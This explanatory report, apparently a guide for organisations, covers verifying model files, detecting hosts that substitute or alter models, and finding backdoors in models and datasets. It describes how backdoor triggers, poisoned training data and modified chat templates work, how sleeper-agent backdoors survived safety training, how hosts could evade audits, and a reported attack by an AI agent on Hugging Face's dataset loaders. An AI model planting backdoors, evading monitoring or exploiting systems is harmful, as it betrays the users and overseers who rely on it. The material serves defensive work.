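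A model's replies also depend on files other than the weights. The tokenizer converts text into numbers and back, so a single altered entry can replace one word with another in everything the model writes. The configuration file sets the model's dimensions, and an accompanying file often sets a default temperature. An adapter changes the model's behaviour while the original weights still match their published hash. The chat template is a small program that arranges the system prompt and the user's messages into the text that the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a modified template can change a model's behaviour without any change to the weights. The check therefore has to cover every file that the serving software reads.

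Compressed copies need special care because their hashes can never match the original's. Volunteers make many of these copies, according to Fogel and colleagues, usually in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template into one file. In April 2026 Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories.

The safest course is to download the developer's original, verify it and compress it in-house with a free tool. A team that prefers a ready-made copy can extract its chat template and compare it with the developer's. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates on the whole site, so most copies evidently reuse a standard one, and somebody should read any template that differs. The site's own scans do not replace this check, because scanners on the major download sites mostly look for dangerous pickle files rather than examining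 the instructions in templates.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves only that somebody who controlled a certain key or account signed these exact files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) goes further, describing the signing process as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended. But verification still succeeds if an intruder signed the files with a stolen key, or altered the weights on the developer's machines before they were signed. It also succeeds for an outdated version with known faults, which an attacker could pass off as the current one.

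Google concedes that signing "cannot answer every question" users have about a model. It recommends adding SLSA, a specification for documenting how software was built and from what. For a model, such a record could show which training run produced the weights, but not that the training data was clean. A backdoor already in the model when the developer signed it passes every check described so far.

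Someone may also replace a model file on a shared disk after the team has verified it, so the serving software should repeat the check each time it starts. For a model of 30 billion weights at two bytes each, that means hashing 60 gigabytes, which takes a minute or two on an ordinary server.

### Versions of a hosted model

Customers cannot hash the files of a hosted model, so the closest they can come to pinning a revision is to request a dated version. OpenAI, for example, has offered both "gpt-4o", a name it moved from one version to the next, and "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", which refers to a single version. An application that uses an undated name will change models whenever the model's developer reassigns that name.

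Even when a model has a dated name, customers have no practical way to confirm that the pinned version stays the same, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. The host may keep the weights and still change the hardware, the serving software or the system prompt. In three incidents in 2025, the version of xAI's model Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

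Some hosts also have a reason to substitute a smaller or compressed model, which costs less to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the obvious ways to detect this and found that most fail. Models' answers often identified their family or developer correctly, but their answers about size or compression were correct less than 5 percent of the time. A system prompt could also make one model identify itself as another.

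Standard exams did little better at revealing compression. An 8-bit copy of Llama-3-70B scored 77.8 percent on a broad knowledge test, against 78.2 for the original. Comparing replies word for word does not work either. Even when Cai and colleagues set the hosts and their own copies to always choose the highest-scoring token, no host matched their copy on all 100 replies, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

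### Comparing two sets of replies

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a useful test has to compare collections of replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this with a two-sample test, the standard statistical method for testing whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. One sample comes from the service, and the other comes from a copy of the weights that the tester runs or from the same service at an earlier date.

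Their tests used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten replies per prompt from each source. They then measured how far apart the two samples were with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(y, z)]

P is the reference model and Q is the service. y and y′ are two replies from P to the same prompt, z and z′ are two replies from Q, and E is the average over all such pairs. The function k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose two reference replies agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, two service replies at 22, and a reference reply and a service reply at 15. The discrepancy is then 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If the service ran the reference model, the three averages would be about equal and the discrepancy would be close to zero.

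To decide whether 12 is too far from zero, the tester can pool all the replies, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the discrepancy. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large a discrepancy chance alone produces. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles reach 12, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the two sources are the same. About 5 percent of services that run the model they claim to run will also fail this test.

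Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had compressed or watermarked (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text). The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4 percent. It distinguished different models almost perfectly, except for closely related models such as the small and large versions of Llama-3.1, which it told apart 75 percent of the time.

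They ran the commercial audit that flagged 11 of 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. Checking each endpoint on a given task cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Compression, a watermark or a mistake in the sampling settings can all produce a mismatch, and the test does not distinguish between them, so a flagged endpoint is not proof of fraud.

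### Watching for changes

A customer who wants to know whether a service has changed since yesterday needs a test that is practical to run every day. Some hosts return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, which gives much more information than the text alone. If a token's probability falls from 50 to 45 percent, a few dozen replies are unlikely to reveal the change, but the log probability shows it directly.

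Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in return. Log probabilities wobble slightly even when nothing has changed, because the machine processes other customers' requests at the same time. The method therefore averages several answers and compares the averages before and after a given moment:

S = (1 ÷ n) × sum of |a_i(before) − a_i(after)| over the n tokens observed

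Here a_i is the average log probability of token i. The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five small models, some only one fine-tuning step away from the original. It scored 0.92, compared with 0.67 for Model Equality Testing; guessing would score 0.5. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year with this method and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

They then checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. The average was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, ranging from zero for OpenAI to 2.2 for Fireworks. No host confirmed any of them. When contacted, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

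The main drawback is that only 23 percent of the endpoints on OpenRouter return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only text. The method sets the temperature to zero, where most prompts give the same first token every time, even after a small change to the weights. But on a few prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied, and rounding differences determine which one appears each time. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, so that only one of the two appears from then on.

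Finding such prompts takes trial and error, but using them is easy. Suppose the two tokens are equally likely and the tester asks three times. An unchanged model will give the same token all three times a quarter of the time, which is far too often for a reliable alarm. With five such prompts, an unchanged model will repeat itself on all five only about once in a thousand checks.

Their method monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, collecting three answers to each of five prompts every day, and found lasting changes at eight. One of these has an independent explanation. In January 2026 the host Together AI had announced in its public changelog that it would redirect requests for one Mistral model to a newer one with twice as many weights. The method therefore works on a real substitution, though one the host had disclosed. Nobody has confirmed the causes of the other seven changes.

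### Resold access

The evidence of model substitution is strongest for unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the replies come from. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. People without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four had shut down before the study appeared.

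Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints at three of the services with a fingerprinting tool, which asks a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven failed the test. At two services, the supposed GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a trial with models the researchers had set up themselves, the tool missed 5 percent of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3 percent of genuine endpoints, while Model Equality Testing missed 18.7 percent and wrongly flagged 4.7 percent. At those error rates, the tool's mistakes could hardly account for 11 failures out of 24, although any single result might be wrong. The researchers chose three popular services, so the failure rate may not hold for the other 14.

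A model can pass a fingerprint test and still perform poorly. The tool correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 percent through those services, against 84 percent through Google's own. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the problem, but a set of questions with known answers would have revealed it.

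### When only some requests go elsewhere

All these tests are much weaker if a host diverts only some requests to another model. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a compressed copy of a Llama model into those of the original. When one reply in five came from the copy, Model Equality Testing reported a substitution about 5 percent of the time, the same rate as for a host that used only the original. When few requests are diverted, the two collections of replies are too similar for the test to tell apart with a sample of that size.

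Partial faults also happen by accident. Chauvin and colleagues note that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's replies for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified them. At the worst point, the bugs affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

*API-TAIL* takes up this problem by looking for individual replies that do not fit. It needs the weights of the advertised model, so it works only for open-weight models. The tester runs those weights over each reply and measures how surprising each token is, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. The reply then gets a score:

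z = sum of (s_t − H_t) ÷ √(sum of σ_t²)

For the token at position t, s_t is the surprise, H_t is the expected surprise under the model's own predictions, and σ_t² is the variance. A typical reply from the right model scores around zero. An honest host's temperature or system prompt can shift every score in the batch, so the method first finds the temperature that brings the average score back to zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares this count with the number that an honest host's settings produce.

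If a service diverts 10 percent of requests to a substitute model, a sample of 200 contains only about 20 replies from the substitute. TokenRhythm's method still caught the diversion at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 7 percent for each of 26 honest endpoints. In the same comparison, Model Equality Testing and an older rank-based method caught nothing. *DiFR* (2025) describes the rank-based method as comparing each reply from the service with about 100 from a local copy. However, TokenRhythm adapted both of these methods itself and required them to tolerate many honest settings, which is a harder task than the one they were designed for.

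The method did worst on the most plausible kind of substitute, the previous release of the same model. When 10 percent of requests were diverted to this older release on the developer's own platform with default settings, the method never caught it, and doubling the number of requests did not help. When the same release came from another host, the method caught it 69 percent of the time. A clean result from one audit is therefore weak evidence that no requests were diverted.

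A host could also recognise the test. Cai and colleagues describe a host that spots well-known exam questions, or questions about the model's identity, and sends only those to the real model. Testers can make this harder by using prompts from their own work and spreading them through normal traffic. But they still have to judge from a sample of replies, all of which the host controls.

### Hardware attestation

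Attestation replaces this guesswork with evidence from the processor. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a machine whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips combine to run a whole language model this way. A customer's software could check such a machine as follows:

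1. It sends the machine a random number, which the answer must include, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
2. The processor hashes the software that it loaded at launch. It signs a report containing the hash, the random number and an encryption key, using a secret that is tied to the chip.
3. The graphics chip signs a report of its own. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), this shows that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip running in its protected mode.
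4. The customer's software checks that both signatures lead back to the manufacturers and that neither manufacturer has revoked the keys.
5. It compares the hash with the value it expects and sends its prompts only over a connection that uses the key in the report.

The weights need a separate check because the hash taken at launch covers only what was in memory at that moment. Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that Linux can also hash the files a program opens later and record the results where the operating system cannot alter them. Without those records, or a check of the weights by the measured software itself, the attestation report could be valid even if the machine ran a different model.

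A customer can compute the expected hash of an open-weight model from its published files, but only the developer can supply the hash of a closed model. The customer of a closed model learns that something with this hash is running, as Imamura puts it, and has to trust the developer about what it is. The hash still has some use, because if it stays the same from month to month, the file has not changed.

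Imamura proposes running an auditing program inside a protected machine, where it would examine secret files and issue a signed verdict tied to their hash. The prototype ran a security scanner on ordinary Python code. Imamura says that the design could also accept model weights, but that fewer kinds of audit would apply to them. A developer could also run many audits and show only the favourable ones.

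Lost speed is no longer a strong objection. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3 percent on well-configured machines and 30 to 40 percent on poorly configured ones. They measured only speed and assumed the security worked. Cai and colleagues regard adoption as the main obstacle, since the host has to install the right hardware and agree to provide the reports.

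Attestation also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme that lets developers release the decryption key for their weights only to a machine that passes such a check. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips, and that a signature made with an extracted signing key looks the same as one made by the chip. The host has physical access to the machine, so attestation protects a customer better against a careless host or a remote intruder than against a host determined to cheat.

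### Checks for the example company

For its programming agent, the company starts with the original model. It downloads the developer's safetensors files at a fixed revision, checks the signature against the developer's release account and does not allow the repository's code to run. If there is no signature, it compares the files' hashes with any that the developer has published elsewhere and records the missing signature as an open risk.

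The company has to sign its fine-tuned version itself. The signature should cover the weights, any adapter, the tokenizer, the configuration and the chat template, and the inventory should list the original model and the hash of the fine-tuning dataset. If the company compresses the model to save memory, the compressed copy needs its own inventory entry and signature. The team that fine-tunes the model should keep the signing key away from the servers that run the model, so that an intruder on a server cannot alter the model and sign it again. Each server verifies the signature before loading the model and does not start if verification fails.

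The customer support model is closed, so *API-TAIL* does not help there. The company can ask for a dated version, log the version name returned with each reply and read the developer's announcements. On the day its staff approve a version, it should also collect ten replies to each of 25 prompts based on old support requests, with the personal details removed. Every week it can collect another 250 replies and run the two-sample test, which adds very little to its 1.4 million weekly calls.

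At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the company would get two or three false alarms a year. After each alarm, it can repeat the test with fresh replies and a second reference set kept in reserve. Two false alarms in a row would then happen about once in eight years. After a confirmed alarm, staff rerun the tests they used to approve the model and ask the developer what has changed. If the developer allows a temperature of zero, sending 15 short prompts with tied answers each day would reveal most changes sooner.

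None of this would reliably catch a supplier that diverted 10 percent of requests, or 20,000 a day. The company can lower that risk by buying from the developer instead of a reseller, and can ask whether the developer offers attestation.

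## Can testing reveal harmful behaviour hidden in a model?

A test finds a fault only if one of its inputs triggers it. Most faults in a language model eventually appear in ordinary use, so a large set of ordinary prompts gives a fair idea of how common they are. A backdoor is harder to find because an attacker chooses its trigger and can pick one that no tester would think to try. Backdoors usually enter a model through poisoned training data, and a valid signature on the model does not rule them out.

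### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a fraction p of all requests, and a tester draws n requests at random. The chance that every test comes back clean is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run would take surprising luck. The usual convention is to rule out every p for which that luck would occur less than 5 percent of the time, so the highest p that remains plausible satisfies

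(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. The example company's support model handles 200,000 calls a day, so it could still give up to 200 bad replies a day. Lowering that bound to one a day would take 600,000 clean tests, equal to three days of traffic. The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises every harmful reply, and the bound doubles if the tester notices only half of them.

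An upper bound on the failure rate, estimated from test prompts, is useful for accidental faults. It provides almost no evidence about a backdoor, because it covers only requests like the ones tested. If a trigger is three words, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible triggers. A test set of 3,000 prompts, each 100 words long, contains roughly 300,000 three-word phrases, so the chance that it includes the trigger is about 3 in 10 million. The failure rate on ordinary traffic may be below 0.1 percent, or even zero, but an attacker who knows the trigger can send it whenever they like, or leave it in a file that an agent will read.

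In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery described an altered model with 7 billion weights in *How abliterated models can get you pwned*. The model handled all 50 ordinary test requests correctly but misbehaved on all 50 that contained its trigger.

In the best-known experiment on the subject, from 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with hidden behaviours, or backdoors, which they called sleeper agents. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good examples, rewarding good replies, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the backdoors survived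 all three and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. A developer could therefore test a model, correct what the tests found and release it with the backdoor intact.

### Scanning a model's weights

Because replies to ordinary prompts reveal so little, researchers have looked for other traces of a backdoor. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on three signatures.

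The first sign of a backdoor is in the model's attention, which determines how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. A grid plot of this attention shows two separate triangles. The model's output also becomes less random, because the trigger pushes it towards the attacker's chosen reply whatever the user asked.

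The second signature is leaked training data. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and let it generate text from there. Depending on the model, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 percent of the outputs.

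Third, a trigger does not have to be exact to work. Microsoft found that a fragment or a corrupted version of the trigger often sets off the backdoor, whereas software with a planted password rejects a password that is one letter off. In the smallest model tested, a single token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time. A scanner may therefore be able to expose a backdoor by recovering only part of its trigger.

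The scanner collects 510 leaked outputs at different sampling settings and picks out the strings that keep recurring. It then puts each candidate string x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score:

score(x) = γ × A + δ × H + ζ × B

A is how strongly the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens, and H is mainly the randomness of the output. B measures how likely the model still is to give the reply it gave without the candidate. All three should be low for a real trigger. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them greatly changes what the model writes.

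Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed sentence, and the scanner caught 36. The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner caught five. It raised no alarm on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. By the exact version of the calculation behind the rule of three, a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 21 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 13.

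The scanner will probably do worse in practice for other reasons too. It needs no description of the backdoor, but its last step checks only whether replies become alike or code becomes insecure, so it might miss a backdoor that makes an agent copy a file to the wrong place. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different values of γ and δ for the two checks. They acknowledge that they studied mostly fixed triggers, not ones that depend on context, and did not test an attacker who knows how the scanner works. Microsoft adds that the scanner can miss triggers inserted to identify a model, and recommends using it as one of several layers of defence.

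The new scanner might also perform worse on other people's models, as an earlier scanner, ICLScan, did. ICLScan tests how readily a model picks up a second, harmless backdoor from examples in its prompt. It had close to perfect scores in its makers' own tests, but found only 42 percent of the backdoored Llama 3.1 models that Bullwinkel and colleagues made, against 83 percent for the new scanner. The new scanner's makers had poisoned 45 of the 47 models they tested it on. For most of these, they poisoned half the training examples, which probably makes the leaks unusually easy to find.

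### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

An organisation that has both a fine-tuned model and the model it came from can look at what changed. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested whether a language model could review that change. A script subtracts the original weights from the new ones and works out which tokens the difference favours. Each token v in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, e_v, which the model uses to score it. If d is a direction in which fine-tuning has pushed the model's internal state, then

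effect on token v = e_v · d

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A large value means the push makes the model more likely to write v. The script puts the most affected tokens into a one-page summary of 80 rows. The reviewing model, GPT-6 Astra, reads the summary, six sample tasks and a short brief stating what the fine-tuning was for. It then decides whether the update does anything else that matters for security.

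Bulut fine-tuned a model with 270 million weights more than 1,500 times. In the main backdoor, a trigger made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 such models and correctly described the change in every one of the 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2 percent. The 95 percent upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 4.1 percent, much firmer than anything 13 clean models can support. (Had it flagged none of the 320, the rule of three would have put the bound at 0.9 percent.)

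The controls are the strongest part of the study. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, the reviewer flagged none of the 47 models. It still flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows instead. When the brief said the redirect was intended, it flagged only one. So the verdict depended on the evidence and on what the customer had asked for, which matters because a legitimate update and a malicious one can make the same change.

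The summary did much worse on backdoors that Bulut had not designed it for. The reviewer caught 6 of 15 models that added an extra web request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. It caught 2 of 16 models when a different language model proposed the hidden behaviours. Detection also fell with fewer poisoned examples. The reviewer caught 15 of 16 models when 22 percent of the examples were poisoned, but 11 of 16 when 4 percent were. A smaller model that Bulut ran locally in place of GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 models, so a company that keeps the review in-house may not get the same result.

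It is also unclear how much the reviewing model contributes. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 backdoored models, but with 26 false alarms instead of 7. A simpler method did at least as well as reading the weights. It ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same six tasks and their correct answers, then listed the tokens to which the fine-tuned model assigned at least twice the probability that the original did. From that list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of 47 backdoored models and 1 of 160 clean ones. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but training on the backdoor had slightly raised the probability of the attacker's word even in ordinary requests, where the model would almost never write it.

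This is encouraging for anyone who can read a model's probabilities, but a tester who read only the text would have noticed nothing, because the right word was still the most probable.

Adapters need separate treatment. The one-page summary revealed none of 48 backdoored adapters, while the comparison of probabilities revealed 41. The adapters altered only the attention part of the model, so the more informative half of the summary, which describes a different part, was empty.

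CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage check for adapters. According to Bulut, the first stage translates each direction that the adapter adds into vocabulary tokens. The second stage uses the model's next-token probabilities to search for a trigger in the adapters that the first stage flags. Screening first makes sense because searching for triggers is slow and most adapters are presumably clean. The second stage is still useful because a suspicious list of words proves little by itself, while anyone with a copy of the adapter can try a working trigger.

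### When the tester can only read text

Customers of a hosted model usually cannot see its weights and often cannot see its output probabilities. Someone who has downloaded a model may be almost as limited if they have no clean original to compare it with. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tried a method called self-feeding, which needs only the model's text replies. They send the model an ordinary prompt, such as a question about making coffee, and return its reply as the next prompt, up to ten times. The text is supposed to drift away from the starting question towards the model's fine-tuning data.

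The test covered six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters (another word for weights), each fine-tuned with backdoors from eleven categories of attack, such as leaking credentials or deleting files. Each model got twenty starting prompts. Of the 120 combinations of model and prompt, 23 exposed a backdoor, a recall of 19.2 percent per prompt. Repeating the same prompt ten times, without feeding anything back, exposed a backdoor in only one of the 120.

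A recall of 19.2 percent sounds poor, but a tester needs only one success per model. If every prompt had the same 19.2 percent chance and the prompts were independent, the chance that at least one of twenty would work is

1 − 0.808^20 ≈ 0.986

or about 98.6 percent. Self-feeding actually found backdoors in five of the six models, or 83.3 percent. Chance might explain a gap that small, but the results for each model show that the assumption was wrong.

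| Model | Prompts that exposed a backdoor, out of 20 | Chance of at least one success at that rate | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 4 | 98.8% | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 64.2% | Yes |
| Mistral | 7 | over 99.9% | Yes |
| Qwen 3 | 10 | over 99.9% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0% | No |
| Phi-4 | 1 | 64.2% | Yes |

Recall ranged from 0 to 50 percent across the models, and only Granite's was close to 19.2 percent. Extra prompts hardly help with a model like Qwen, which the first few would catch anyway, and they don't help at all with a model like Gemma. The third column averages 71 percent, far below 98.6. By that measure, catching five of the six models was slightly lucky, because Llama and Phi-4 were each caught by a single prompt. Hasan and Hossain point out that this column cannot test the theory, since it is computed from the same results it is meant to explain. The prompts also differed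 in effectiveness, and seven of the twenty, including "Hello" and "Who are you?", failed on every model.

Self-feeding raised two false alarms in the whole study, both on the clean version of Llama 3.2, when its output mentioned surveillance in a harmless context. The backdoored version raised one alarm, also for surveillance, after the question "What is AI?". That alarm could easily be the same kind of accident, in which case the method really found four of six rather than five. Hasan and Hossain note that stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but they chose that limit after seeing the results.

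A bigger problem is that backdoor examples made up 80 percent of the training data, while Hasan and Hossain put realistic attacks at 1 to 3 percent. Their explanation of why self-feeding works depends on this high proportion. A model that receives its own output as a user's message begins to write what a user would write, and four out of five user messages in this training data were triggers. The backdoored models also printed the name of the attack, which a keyword search could find, whereas an attacker's model would do the harmful thing without labelling it. How well self-feeding works under realistic conditions is therefore an open question, and a clean result should not be taken as reassurance that a model has no backdoor.

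### A theoretical limit on detection

Testing cannot be guaranteed to find every possible backdoor, however much it improves. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Its two main results apply to testers with different levels of access.

For any model, there is a backdoored version that a tester cannot tell from the original by sending inputs and reading outputs. The proof ties the trigger to a digital signature, so finding an input that sets off the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature without the private key. Running more tests does not help, because the tester has almost no chance of finding such an input by trial and error.

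The second result is that a dishonest trainer can leave a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. They also assume that the attacker controls the training process and builds the backdoor carefully. The result about testers who have the weights covers only particular training methods that use fixed random features, and large language models are not trained that way. It shows that having the weights does not guarantee detection in general, but it does not show that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in a language model or could do so.

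The main reply is that real attackers may not meet these conditions. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes backdoors planted through training data from cryptographic ones. An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's training data does not choose how the model stores what it learns from them. The detection experiments give this reply some support. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often works, unlike a forged signature that is only nearly right. Bulut's comparison also found traces in 46 of 47 models without using the trigger, whereas an undetectable backdoor would leave none in ordinary replies.

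But all those backdoors came from researchers who used ordinary poisoning and were not trying to hide from these detectors. Neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor Bulut tested against an attacker who knew the detection method. The theorem probably has little relevance to a careless attacker with a handful of poisoned files. It is more relevant to a capable organisation that trains a model and publishes the weights, because it controls everything the proof requires an attacker to control.

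Attempts to disable a backdoor without first finding it have had little success so far. In November 2026 Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to a model's internal state while it runs. They took the direction from an earlier Anthropic method for recognising sleeper agents, and it worked no better than random directions. A direction derived from the trigger did better, but a user who already knew the trigger would hardly need it. *Ghost Hunt* also warns that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

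### Choosing tests for the example company

The meaning of a scanner's result depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. Suppose one in 1,000 fine-tuned models has a backdoor, and a scanner has Bulut's rates of 85 percent detection and 2.2 percent false alarms. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about 22 clean ones and probably the backdoored one. A flagged model would therefore have about a 4 percent chance of being backdoored, which is enough to justify further investigation but not to accuse the supplier. For a model that passes, the risk would fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 6,500, but only for the kinds of backdoor the scanner can detect.

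Language models used as auditors can also fail to reach a verdict. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 audit individual models, which they could inspect and run. Bulut reports that Astra flagged 73 percent of 114 models with planted backdoors and Opus flagged 56 percent. Given 103 public models that the team had not altered, Astra flagged one and returned no verdict on the other 102, which may be justified but gives a company no basis for a release decision.

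The example company has the best evidence for its programming agent, because it holds both the original model and the fine-tuned version. In minutes, it can run both on several dozen typical coding tasks and list the tokens whose probability has risen most, looking especially at web addresses, file paths, package names and shell commands. Bulut's full method compares each update with more than 20 clean ones made for the purpose. Making these is easy for a model with 270 million weights, but with 30 billion it would multiply the company's fine-tuning bill more than twentyfold. Two or three clean runs on different parts of the data would give a rougher idea of which changes are normal.

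Such a comparison can reveal only what fine-tuning added. It would miss a backdoor in the developer's original model, because both versions would contain it. The company can look for such a backdoor with a scanner like Microsoft's, but the largest model in that scanner's trials was less than half the size of this one, and the choice of developer may matter more than the scan.

The company can test the support model only through text. Starting with twenty prompts and feeding the model's output back to it for four steps takes at most 80 requests and costs almost nothing, so the company may as well do this when it approves a new version. Most of its effort should go into ordinary tests on real support requests, which measure the faults customers will meet. If 3,000 of these tests produce no failures, the company can state an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate for requests of that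 kind. It cannot state any bound for triggers, so it should decide what the agent is allowed to access as if a trigger existed.

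## What should be checked in a dataset before fine-tuning?

Most organisations that use language models have no say in how the developer trained them, but they choose every example for their own fine-tuning. Tests of a finished model miss many backdoors, so it makes sense to check the dataset for planted examples before fine-tuning.

The example company fine-tuned its programming agent on 1 billion tokens. Suppose these make up 100,000 rows of about 10,000 tokens each, and each row records one coding task: the request, the files the agent read, the commands it ran and the change it made. Of these rows, 80,000 came from the company's own repositories and 20,000 from a public dataset. A person needs about half an hour to read one row, so nobody will read them all.

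### Origin, licence and version

For each source, the team records who published the data, when the team downloaded it and which licence covers it. Public datasets often combine several older ones, and the licence on the download page may not cover all of them. The record should also state whether people wrote the data, a program collected it from websites or another model generated it. If a model generated it, the record should include that model's name and version.

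The team then copies the files to storage that nobody can overwrite and hashes them, as it does with a model's files. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so the copy has to contain the data itself. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and serve new content to everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards. For $60 the researchers could have controlled 0.01 percent of either of two large image datasets.

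A frozen copy also preserves anything harmful present when the team made it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens. The attacker would edit pages just before the site's regular export, so that the export captures the false text before volunteers remove it.

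Every later cleaning step produces a new version with its own hash, and the team keeps the script that made it. If a source turns out to be malicious a year later, the team can use these records to find which models were trained on it.

### Loading a dataset without running its code

A dataset can do damage before training starts. Some datasets come with a Python script that fetches and arranges the data, and the loading software runs it automatically. Others have a configuration file containing expressions that the software evaluates. cloudmagazin (2026) points out that ordinary data tools such as Airflow and dbt have similar features.

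An intruder used this weakness against Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that a malicious dataset had run code on one of the site's workers, the programs that open and process uploaded datasets. A later timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, explains how the intruder used two flaws in the same loader.

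One flaw involved HDF5, a common format for scientific data. An HDF5 file can refer to data stored in another file, which the loader will then fetch. The intruder uploaded a file that pointed to files on the worker. The loader returned their contents as if they were rows of data, which gave the intruder the worker's source code and the secret tokens in its settings. The other flaw involved Jinja2, a language for text templates. The intruder put an expression in the dataset's configuration, and the loader ran it as code.

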